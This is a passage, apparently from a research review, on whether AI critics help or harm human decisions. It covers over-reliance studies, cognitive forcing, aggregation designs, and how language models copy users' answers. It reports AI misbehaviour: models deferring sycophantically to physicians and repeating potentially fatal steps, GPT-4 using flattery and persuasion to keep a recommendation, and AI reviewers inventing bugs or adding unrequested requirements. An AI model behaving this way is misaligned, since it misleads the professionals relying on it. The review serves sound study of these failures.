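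Discussion may have worked better because people could see and dispute the AI's reasons. The model added 11 percentage points for applicants from the United States and subtracted 4 for those from Asia, and 15 of the 48 people who discussed decisions with it noticed a bias. But the extra time could also explain the result, since a decision took a median of 236 seconds with discussion and 33 without it. The study had no group that spent as long on each applicant without discussion, so it can't show how much the AI's comments contributed.

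### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed that AI systems should help people weigh competing hypotheses instead of recommending an answer and defending it. Such a system supplies evidence about the options, whether or not the person has already chosen one, rather than challenging the person or another AI. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does this for images of skin lesions, showing the evidence for and against several diagnoses.

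One way to measure such evidence is its weight, which compares how often a finding occurs when a hypothesis is true and when it is false:

Weight of evidence = log [P(finding | hypothesis true) / P(finding | hypothesis false)]

Suppose that 40% of borrowers who default have large debts, compared with 10% of those who repay. The café owner's large debts then have a weight of log 4 in favour of default, or about +1.4 using natural logarithms. If 30% of those who default and 90% of those who repay have never missed a repayment, her clean record has a weight of log ⅓, or about −1.1. If the two findings are independent within each group, the weights add up to +0.3, which slightly favours default before the officer considers how common defaults are.

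An officer who adds up the weights has more or less worked out the system's recommendation. This may be why withholding the recommendation made little difference in Tian and colleagues' experiment. People who saw evidence for and against each price category switched to the model's hidden prediction in 39% of disagreements, almost as often as those who saw the prediction itself.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Towards the New XAI*. People who received weighted evidence relied on the AI less and made more accurate decisions than people who received a recommendation, but under-reliance increased slightly. The two studies calculated the evidence differently, which may partly explain why their results differ.

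Weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting an answer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) suggests that the extra effort is worthwhile when the stakes are fairly high and the person has time to explore the options. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best when an organisation must make decisions on a large scale.

### Explanations phrased as questions

Tian and colleagues describe a smaller change tested by Danry and colleagues (2023), whose system turned an explanation into a question of the form "If this reason is true, does this conclusion follow?" People who saw these questions were better at spotting logically flawed claims than people who saw the same kind of explanation as a statement.

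The AI chose which reason to ask about, and participants had not given any reasons of their own. The experiment tested how people judge claims, so it doesn't show what happens when an AI questions a decision someone has already made. An AI's choice of questions can also mislead. If it keeps asking the loan officer about the café owner's debts, she may conclude that the debts are the problem even though it never said so.

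### Critics in group decisions

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared criticism of people with criticism of an AI's advice. Groups of two or three predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member first made a prediction alone, and then the group saw a statistical model's prediction and discussed the case. In some groups, GPT-3.5 acted as a devil's advocate, instructed to argue against either the majority's first view or the model's prediction. It either raised three objections at the start of the discussion or took part throughout.

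Only one of the four versions significantly improved accuracy compared with groups that had no devil's advocate. That version argued against the model's prediction throughout the discussion and raised accuracy by 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). Because the interval barely excludes zero and there were four comparisons, the improvement could easily be due to chance. Arguing against the majority, the only arrangement meant to criticise a human decision, had no significant effect. That comparison included just 40 groups with a devil's advocate, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

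The distinction between criticising the model's advice and criticising a person's reasoning was less clear in practice. The successful version of the devil's advocate, which opposed the model throughout the discussion, replied only to people who took the model's side, and it questioned their reasoning.

The model gave wrong advice in an average of 3.5 of the eight cases, so a critic had many errors to correct. If the model were more accurate, a critic told to oppose every prediction would mostly argue against correct ones. The devil's advocate in *Beyond Recommender* increased under-reliance, which is consistent with people becoming warier of all advice.

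Groups in the one successful condition rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so people may dislike criticism that helps them. They may also find it isn't worth the effort. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in groups with senior and junior members. One junior participant felt less isolated because of it, but another said that deciding without AI would take less energy if the outcome was going to be the same.

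### When the critic is wrong

The most serious objection to AI critique is that a mistaken critique may persuade people to abandon good decisions. Unlike a wrong second answer, which only contradicts them, it also gives them a reason to change their minds. Fischer's group saw something similar in the design studies, where users who did not understand the program's suggestions tended to follow them anyway.

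Three of the experiments described above exposed people to mistaken criticism or argument. In the house-price study the model behind the criticism was wrong in a fifth of cases, and in the admissions study the AI was wrong in about half. The devil's advocate in the group study objected to its target whether the target was right or wrong.

The admissions study counts against the strongest form of the objection, that argument makes the AI's mistakes more convincing. People who discussed the decision with the AI ended up sharing 47% of its mistakes, compared with 65% for people who only saw a prediction and explanation. But the AI in that study was designed to concede when someone argued well, and it used GPT-3.5, which was a weaker writer than current models. The critic in the house-price study chose its objections to fit each person's reasons, but it used fixed wording and could not answer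 counterarguments.

These studies also used the older measure of over-reliance, which includes mistakes people had already made on their own. They didn't separate sound comments from unsound ones. A model that predicts the wrong price may still correctly point out that someone has ignored the age of the house. To find out how often bad criticism persuades people, researchers would need to look at cases where the person is right and the comment is wrong.

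Other research suggests how persuasive a language model can be when someone disagrees with it. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* (Walsh) describes a study by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues in which 72 consultants used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When the consultants questioned its recommendation, the model supplied more supporting statistics. If they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept the same conclusion, and it answered further questions with a wider range of arguments. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants at 244, so the 72 may be those who tried to check the model's answers.

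In this study people challenged the AI, rather than the AI critiquing people's decisions. The result is still relevant to an AI critic that people can talk to. A loan officer who disputes an objection will want the system to reconsider it, but when GPT-4 was challenged, it gave new arguments for its answer instead. The education writer Stephen Downes notes that the model dates from 2023, and he doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, the consultants may have heard a one-sided case for a reasonable choice. The study is therefore better evidence of how the model argued than of how much harm its arguments did.

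*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) measured persuasion on a much larger scale, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Across four experiments, AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the human experts chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The AI's advantage seemed to come from producing more information, faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

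The research was about political communication, where people often disagree without either side being wrong. A professional with the case in front of her may be harder to persuade, particularly if she can check what the AI tells her. Even so, an AI critic that raises twenty points about a decision could persuade her by the number of points alone, because a busy person will not check them all.

Checking facts may not be enough, either. Hackenburg's group reported in 2025 that the most persuasive models and prompts also produced less accurate claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), however, a chatbot changed people's minds even though 95.7% of its claims scored above the researchers' threshold for accuracy. A critique can also be made up of true statements and still support the wrong decision. For example, the new loan might let the café owner replace large debts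 with one that is easier to repay. The officer could confirm everything the system told her about those debts and still wrongly reject the loan.

The results on message length suggest limiting a critic to one or two short objections that the person can check. This should make bad criticism less persuasive, but it would probably weaken good criticism too. Tian and colleagues suggest showing only the most serious problem, but their aim is to reduce the mental effort that their participants disliked.

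## Which other features of a decision aid change over-reliance?

Over-reliance also depends on how much thought an interface requires, whether it describes a problem or recommends an action, and how much work it takes to disagree. Changing these features has sometimes made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, but it has rarely made their decisions more accurate overall. The clearest gains in accuracy come from a procedure in which people make a judgement without first seeing the AI's answer.

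### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor's routine and make her consider alternatives. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether similar interruptions would reduce over-reliance on AI. They suspected that people rarely examine each suggestion and its explanation, and instead form a general view of how good the system is.

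The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. In each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that was similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with figures for carbohydrate and flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. For example, it might miss the rice on a plate and suggest replacing the broccoli.

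Two designs showed the suggestion immediately, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three used cognitive forcing:

- Participants had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- Participants had to wait 30 seconds for it.
- Participants had to answer first, and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
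|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Accuracy across all the meals rose by only one percentage point. The 19-point improvement on the quarter of meals the AI got wrong should have raised it by nearly five, which suggests that people did about five points worse on the meals the AI got right.

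The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other. A required first answer may therefore work no better than a short delay, although the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The delay is roughly the opposite of the countdown that led pathologists to give the AI's predictions more weight.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but average ratings of trust and of how much they wanted to use the system were not significantly lower. These ratings only partly support the researchers' claim that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Their main evidence is a correlation: people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. That could happen with any design if trusting people follow AI more.

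The benefit also varied with need for cognition, the trait of enjoying mental effort. Among the higher-scoring half of participants, over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%. Among the other half, it fell from 50% to 37%, but this drop was not statistically significant. The researchers worry that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think, and so widens the gap between them and everyone else.

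That conclusion depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who found the right ingredient by 21 percentage points in the higher-scoring half and 17 in the lower-scoring half. The gap was clearer for the complete answer, which also included the best replacement. On the meals where the AI was wrong, accuracy on the complete answer rose from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring half and from 3% to 6% in the lower-scoring half.

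### Later tests of cognitive forcing

Later studies have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations and did particularly badly among people low in need for cognition. One possible reason for the failure is that a second look at a patient's file may not show whether he will become violent, whereas anyone can look at a plate again and see the rice. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

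De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tried to make people think by showing them only part of an explanation and leaving them to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations made people rely less on wrong suggestions than no explanation did. But according to *AI Watchdog*, showing the complete solution, which took people less work, reduced this reliance even more.

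An easily checked explanation can reduce over-reliance without forcing. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they expect to gain. Across its five studies, with 731 participants, explanations helped only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem alone. For instance, a doctor might read one highlighted line in a patient's record but ignore an explanation that takes as long to check as making the diagnosis.

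The type of question users must answer also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people completed writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third had to do both. A control group answered no questions.

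Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Adding a question about changing a step was no better and may have been worse. Participants nevertheless thought that question was more helpful than the one about assumptions, so designers can't rely on users to identify the best design.

This experiment shows that people can think more critically about AI output they have already received, without having to produce their own answer first. But people examined the AI's plan, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an AI questioned a person's plan.

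### Describing a problem or recommending an action

A status display describes a condition, while a command display tells the user what to do about it. If ice forms on an aircraft, for example, a status display might show that the ice is on the tail, and a command display might tell the pilot to raise the flaps.

Sarter and Schroeder compared status displays with command displays in their 2001 paper, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display, and nine formed a baseline group. Accurate information from either display helped pilots deal with the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than the baseline group, especially with command displays and unfamiliar types of icing.

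A pilot with a status display still has to work out how to respond to the condition it reports, and in doing so she may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as the display suggests. If the display gives a command instead, she can follow it without that step. To check the command, she would have to work out what condition would justify it, which is difficult during an approach.

Sarter and Schroeder recommend status displays for high-risk work, including medicine, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Their study had only nine pilots per group, and wrong status information was also harmful, but it is one of the few comparisons that used professionals and varied the kind of information the aid gave them. It suggests, for example, that an AI reviewing a mammogram should point out that the mass has not grown since an earlier scan rather than tell the radiologist to change her grade.

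The previous section's experiments on evidence without a recommendation only partly support this idea. Some people may also benefit more than others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people high in need for cognition gained more from explanations without a recommendation.

Adding written reasons to a recommendation did not eliminate over-reliance in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), in which tutors and lay people made tutoring decisions with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who did not, whatever the format. Tutors who saw only the AI's label gave the wrong answer in 66% of these cases, compared with 75.5% for lay people. When written reasoning came with the label, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The reasoning may have persuaded tutors who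 would otherwise have relied on their own expertise, though a non-significant difference is weak evidence of that.

### Confidence, training and accountability

The researchers who ran the British prescribing experiment had earlier reviewed studies of automation bias from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, list five things that may reduce it:

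- giving information instead of a recommendation
- attaching up-to-date confidence levels to the advice
- changing where the advice appears on the screen
- training users
- emphasising that users are accountable for the decision

The icing experiment supports the suggestion about giving information, but the evidence for showing confidence levels is less encouraging. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's explanation, plus its confidence when it was unsure, did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation.

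The position of advice on the screen probably matters because it affects how easily people notice the advice. Moving it to a corner might protect people from wrong advice, but they would probably also miss more correct advice.

*Check the box!*, a paper on AI in recruitment, describes two flight simulator studies. In one, automation bias fell when people were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the other, participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. Crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone, so adding a second person who sees the same automated output may not protect much against it.

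Wrong advice still misled trained physicians in the trial in Pakistan, but that trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the result on instruction. How easily people can verify the output may also matter. A pilot can compare an alert with an instrument, while a physician may have to reconsider the whole diagnosis.

### When disagreeing takes more work

People can often accept an AI suggestion with one click but have to fill in a form or give a reason to reject it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 online participants. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to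 enter the right one.

The researchers chose the figures themselves and scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. People who had to enter a correction flagged fewer figures, so they missed more of the AI's errors, as the researchers had predicted, but also rejected fewer correct figures. They were right in 68% of cases, compared with 66% for people who only had to flag errors. This advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they spent.

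The extra work therefore increased over-reliance without reducing accuracy. Since only three of the seven figures were correct, a two-point rise in accuracy means wrongful rejections fell by about five percentage points or more. Some people may have accepted figures to avoid typing, while others may have looked for the right figure and found that the AI's was correct after all. We can't tell from the experiment how common each response was.

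With a more accurate AI, the same requirement could improve accuracy by reducing all flagging. If only 5% of the figures were wrong, people would have fewer errors to miss and far more correct figures to reject by mistake. The requirement could still be a bad policy if a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary correction. The accuracy measure also didn't include whether people entered the right figure, so it doesn't show how good the final data would have been.

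Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging an error doesn't create more work for the person who finds it. A similar problem could arise when an AI criticises a person's decision. If a doctor has to write a justification before she can dismiss an alert, accepting it may be easier, even when her original decision was right.

The experiment also tested three other possible influences:

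- **Early impressions.** It made no meaningful difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, although three may be too few to establish trust or suspicion.
- **Money.** A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve accuracy.
- **Attitudes.** People who were more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate.

The finding on attitudes needs particular caution because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which gave sceptical people an advantage. The under-reliance in earlier experiments suggests that sceptical people might do worse than others with an AI that is usually right.

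Participants' ability to check the figures seems to have mattered more than the bonus. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. A larger bonus would probably not have helped someone who didn't understand those rules.

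### Combining separate answers

All these designs leave one person to decide whether to follow the AI. Independent aggregation instead has the person and the AI answer separately, then combines their answers with a fixed rule. For a numerical estimate, the rule could be to average the two answers. For a choice between two options, Berger and colleagues propose the procedure described earlier, in which any answer the person and the AI agree on is accepted and a second person settles disagreements.

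The second person doesn't see the AI's answer, so the procedure amounts to a majority vote among two people and the AI. If all three make errors independently, and both people are equally accurate, then:

Final accuracy = *ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

Here *h* is each person's accuracy and *a* is the AI's. The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it.

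In the earlier worked example, where people were right 75% of the time and the AI 85% of the time, a person who received the AI's advice reached 82.25% accuracy. Independent aggregation would reach about 88.1%, also better than the AI alone, but would need a second person in 32.5% of cases.

Because real errors are rarely independent, Berger and colleagues also tested aggregation on their ten datasets, which contain more than 41,000 real decisions. It was more accurate than AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Aggregation was about 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and about 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. If those differences stayed the same, aggregation would be more accurate overall whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time.

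In five datasets, the researchers could also compare people of different ability. Aggregation improved on AI advice by 8 percentage points for the weakest third, 3.2 for the middle third and 1.9 for the best third. The gains were between 5.6 and 17 points when someone from the best third settled the disagreements, but aggregation did worse than AI advice when someone from the weakest third did.

The procedure also did better than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews. People could barely distinguish these from real ones, so the second person was almost guessing and couldn't settle a disagreement well.

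Part of the gain may come from the extra human judgement, since a second person settled the disagreements, whereas the people who received advice worked alone. The participants also didn't know the researchers would combine their answers this way. A radiologist who knows that an AI and perhaps a colleague will also assess the scan may examine it less carefully.

Aggregation also reduces each person's authority over the decision, although Berger and colleagues argue that it preserves human control because at least one person has independently chosen every final answer. The person who first assesses the case can lose the final say. Suppose a radiologist grades a mass as suspicious because she knows something about the patient's history, while the AI and a second radiologist both grade it as benign. Under a strict version of the rule, the benign grade stands and she has no chance to explain.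 If she and the AI had both wrongly graded the mass as benign, no second radiologist would have reviewed it.

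## Does the AI judge independently once it has seen the human's decision?

Language models often move towards a person's answer once they have seen it, even when instructed to work independently. This makes them less useful as critics, because a reviewer can only correct mistakes that it doesn't also make. If a second radiologist misreads every scan that the first one misreads, she corrects none of those mistakes, however skilled she is. Language models can also have the opposite fault and object to sound decisions.

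### What copying costs

In the earlier example, a second opinion from an AI that was right 85% of the time raised a person's accuracy from 75% to 82.25%.

Now suppose the AI sees her answer before it gives its own, and repeats a share *c* of the mistakes it would have avoided if it had worked alone. With the same switch rates as before (50% when only the AI is right and 30% when only she is):

Final accuracy = 63.75% + (11.25% × 0.7) + (21.25% × (1 − *c*) × 0.5)

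If the AI repeats half of those mistakes, final accuracy is 76.9%, and about three quarters of the benefit of review is lost. If it repeats more than about 68% of them, she would be more accurate without the AI, because it still leads her to change some right answers to wrong ones.

An AI that copies her wrong answers will probably copy her right ones too, and will then contradict fewer good decisions. Accuracy falls more slowly in that case, but the benefit still disappears once the AI copies everything:

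| Share of would-be disagreements in which the AI copies her | Final accuracy if it copies only her mistakes | Final accuracy if it copies right and wrong answers equally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| A quarter | 79.6% | 80.4% |
| Half | 76.9% | 78.6% |
| Three quarters | 74.3% | 76.8% |
| All | 71.6% | 75.0% |

Copying also makes the AI's agreement less informative. On a task with two possible answers, the human is right in 94% of the cases where an independent AI agrees with her. If the AI instead copies her in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, she is right in only 83% of the cases where it agrees, though the screen looks the same. In a system that gives only safety-net alerts, a copied mistake triggers no alert.

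A person and an AI can also make the same error without either copying the other. In the face-matching experiment, people made about a quarter of the AI's mistakes before they saw its answers.

### The physicians' diagnoses in the AI's list

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians in the second-opinion group pasted the case and their own answers into the AI system together. The model had instructions to finish its own analysis of the case before considering the physician's answers. While reading the transcripts, the researcher who ran the sessions noticed signs that the model was not doing this. The research team then checked a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each arm of the trial.

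In 48% of the sampled second-opinion cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list. The researchers also compared the second-opinion physicians' diagnoses with lists that the AI had written from the case alone, in the advice-first group, and all three appeared in only 3% of those lists. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

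The instruction could not guarantee an independent analysis, because a language model generates its output from all the text it has received, and that text already included the physician's answers.

The percentages for diagnoses represent 14 cases and one case out of 29. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the researchers looked for it only after seeing signs of it. The gap for next steps, 15 cases compared with seven, could much more easily be due to chance. The analysis is therefore good evidence that the physicians' answers influenced the AI's list, but a poor basis for estimating how often this happens elsewhere.

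The analysis also doesn't show that the influence did any harm. The AI listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat the physician's three and still add the correct one. The analysis can't show that copying caused the second-opinion group's lower scores on final diagnosis and next steps, either. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, the version published in 2026) describes the trial's effects as hypothesis-generating.

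### A larger test with misleading physicians

Some of the same researchers then tested the hypothesis directly. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the trial's cases with and without physicians' written answers. The share of AI lists containing at least three of the physician's diagnoses rose from 8% without the answers to 79% with them.

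They also tested eight models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some models were run at several settings for how much they reasoned before answering, which made 21 configurations. Each model answered 20 times from the case alone and 20 times after seeing a physician's reasoning. In one version, the researchers made the physician's reasoning wrong by removing the correct diagnosis from her list and replacing her next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest, some of them dangerous.

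After seeing this misleading input, the models included the correct diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. Input that contained the correct diagnosis raised the rate by 20.4 points, but a model could improve just by copying the physician's list, which would give her no new information.

The researchers also challenged the models' diagnoses, arguing for the right diagnosis when a model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one when it was right.

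| Model | Fall in correct diagnoses after misleading input | Changed a wrong diagnosis after a correct argument | Changed a right diagnosis after a wrong argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.8 points | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.2 points | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 10.4 points | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 1.7–4.4 points | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 80B without reasoning | 11.7 points | 94% | 75% |
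| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 3.9 points | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o and Llama changed their answers in response to almost any argument, so their agreement was very weak evidence that the argument was right. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 and Qwen3 kept their correct answers much more often but also rejected most valid corrections. Interfaces that made people warier of AI produced the same trade-off. GPT-5's ability to tell good arguments from bad, measured by d′, was about 1.2 without reasoning and about 0.9 with the most reasoning, so reasoning seems to have made it more resistant to arguments in general without improving its ability to tell which were good. The comparison is rough because the model got different cases wrong at each setting.

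Factors other than reasoning also affect how much accuracy a model loses after misleading input. Gemini 3 Pro lost almost none, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points, and longer reasoning did not clearly reduce the loss.

The models also copied dangerous advice into their recommendations. Of the bad next steps that doctors had rated capable of causing death, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in 20 attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%. A physician who saw one of these steps in the AI's list might take it as independent support for her own idea. Lopez and colleagues did not study how physicians responded, so we don't know how often this would happen.

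### Sycophancy in newer models

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with what its user has said or appears to want. Lopez and colleagues distinguish it from the silent copying in their study, where a diagnosis that seemed independent came from the physician's own notes. Physicians can see when an AI tells them they are right, but they can't easily detect this copying.

Recent models still often agree openly with decisions users have already made. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as which of two job offers to take. Sometimes the question was neutral ("Is the startup the better choice?"), and sometimes the user had already decided ("I've settled on the startup. Is it the better choice?"). On average, the models said yes 24 percentage points more often when the user had decided, and the increase appeared in 105 of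 the 106 models. The study tested both options for every choice, so a model's preference for one option can't explain the result.

Someone who asks for a critique of their decision has already made it, so this wording is close to what an AI reviewer would receive. But the choices had no right answer, and the models could reply only yes or no. A model that approves of either job offer might still object to a harmful prescription.

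Some newer models resisted more obvious requests for approval. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 percentage points less often when the user added "right?" to a statement than when the user asked the neutral question. But it agreed 48 points more often when the user said they had "settled on" the option. A developer who tested only the "right?" wording could wrongly conclude that the model was no longer sycophantic.

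The problem also affects questions with right answers. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that reason about images. Sycophancy in their written reasoning reached 95.7% on questions about pathology images when a user pressed them over several turns. A person reading an AI's reasoning may therefore not notice that it has deferred to the user. In a case study of a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) classified the sentences that did most to lead the model to a user's wrong answer. Plausible but incorrect reasoning made up 41% of them, and in another 22% the model treated the user's suggestion as something the answer had to fit.

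### How training can produce agreement

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to behave as an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and training rewards the kinds they prefer. Everett and colleagues point out that people may prefer answers that agree with or flatter them, in which case the model learns to agree and flatter.

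Suppose people compare two reviews of a plan they wrote. One praises the plan, and the other identifies a real flaw that would take an hour to confirm. If people choose the praise slightly more often, training a model on thousands of these comparisons will push it towards praise, even though nobody intended this.

Parikh found some support for this explanation in four families of models whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. In all four, later training increased agreement with a user who had "settled on" an option. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect rose from 19 to 42 points after direct training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. But researchers disagree about how much people's preferences are to blame. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which also measures sycophancy across stages of training, rejects that explanation in its title.

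Developers can also train against sycophancy, as OpenAI did after problems with GPT-4o in April 2025. Parikh warns that a model trained this way on requests with a particular wording may pass tests that use that wording but still give way to users who phrase things differently.

### Objections to sound decisions

An AI critic is useful only if whether it agrees depends on the work it is judging. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code written by another model. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), these critics caught more bugs than unaided people and found errors in training data that people had rated flawless. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the AI's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

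The critics also invented bugs. People working with a critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic did alone, which suggests they filtered out some of its false objections. The 63% reflects which critiques people preferred and doesn't measure how many of the objections were true.

Newer models still raise false objections. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of code for designing computer chips, and found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) classifies such mistaken rejections. Models added requirements that nobody had asked for, predicted crashes without evidence, or gave too much weight to unlikely inputs. The equivalent in medicine might be an AI that criticises a doctor for omitting a test that no guideline recommends.

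In the running example so far, people never abandon an answer that the AI shares. Suppose instead that an independent AI objects to 20% of the decisions that both it and the person would get right, and that she gives in to 30% of those objections. Her final accuracy falls by 3.8 percentage points (63.75% × 0.2 × 0.3), more than half of her gain from the review.

False objections also take up time people need to check true ones. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, permanently closed their scheme for rewarding bug reports after AI-generated submissions drove the share of reports they could confirm below 5%.

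A model can be both sycophantic and too critical. It might accept a physician's wrong diagnosis and then raise five trivial points about her plan, which would make the review look thorough. Telling a critic to be tougher could therefore produce more trivial points without helping it find the main mistake.

### Having the AI answer first, out of sight

The most direct way to prevent the AI from copying the person's answer is to give it the case without that answer and save its response. The person can still decide before seeing the response, so neither influences the other. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's diagnosis first when a model is highly conformist. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording the clinician's and the model's judgements separately before sharing either, but presents this as an idea to test.

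The AI's saved answer has to remain visible. Lopez and colleagues warn that if the AI sees both answers and writes a summary, the person's view can influence it. Some evidence suggests that an AI's earlier work can protect it from this influence. *Talked Out of the Truth* reports that giving models back the reasoning they had produced without pressure corrected most of their sycophantic answers on one reasoning-heavy task.

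It is less certain whether an AI resists objections better after it has committed to an answer. SycEval, a test of sycophancy, compares objections made before the model answers with objections made after. But *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that SycEval's simplest early objection names an answer while its simplest late one doesn't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of naming an answer.

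This remedy suits what Hagglund called a differential critic, which works out its own solution and compares the person's with it. But an AI has to read a person's reasons to criticise them. A system could combine the two approaches by showing the saved answer beside a critique written later, and flagging any case where the AI's critique approves a decision that conflicts with its saved answer.

### Separate copies and different models

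A fresh instance of the model can't copy the person's answer if it never sees it. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. The models read both people's accounts of 60 disputes, such as a disagreement between roommates about washing up, and judged each one. On average, both models favoured whichever side the user said was her own.

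Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it overcorrect and favour the other side. Another method worked better: replace "my side" and "their side" with letters, have a separate copy of the model judge that version, and show its verdict to the original. But the original accepted 83% of verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't, so some sycophancy returned. The system should therefore show the separate copy's verdict directly to the person, without letting the original overrule it.

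Using separate copies of a model doesn't remove errors that come from the model itself. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a claim that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw, even though some of them had been assigned to attack the claim. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

Lopez and colleagues found a similar limit when they ran each model 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32% to 5% on average, while keeping about 73% of the helpful ones. But GPT-4o still repeated 30% of the potentially fatal steps after this filtering, because they appeared in most of its runs. Majority voting removes errors that vary between runs but leaves consistent ones. For this reason, *RTLReviewBench*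 recommends combining different models, or settling their disagreements by simulation, over asking one model repeatedly. It also found that asking for the reasoning before the verdict improved reviews more than any other change tested.

### Hiding the author and her confidence

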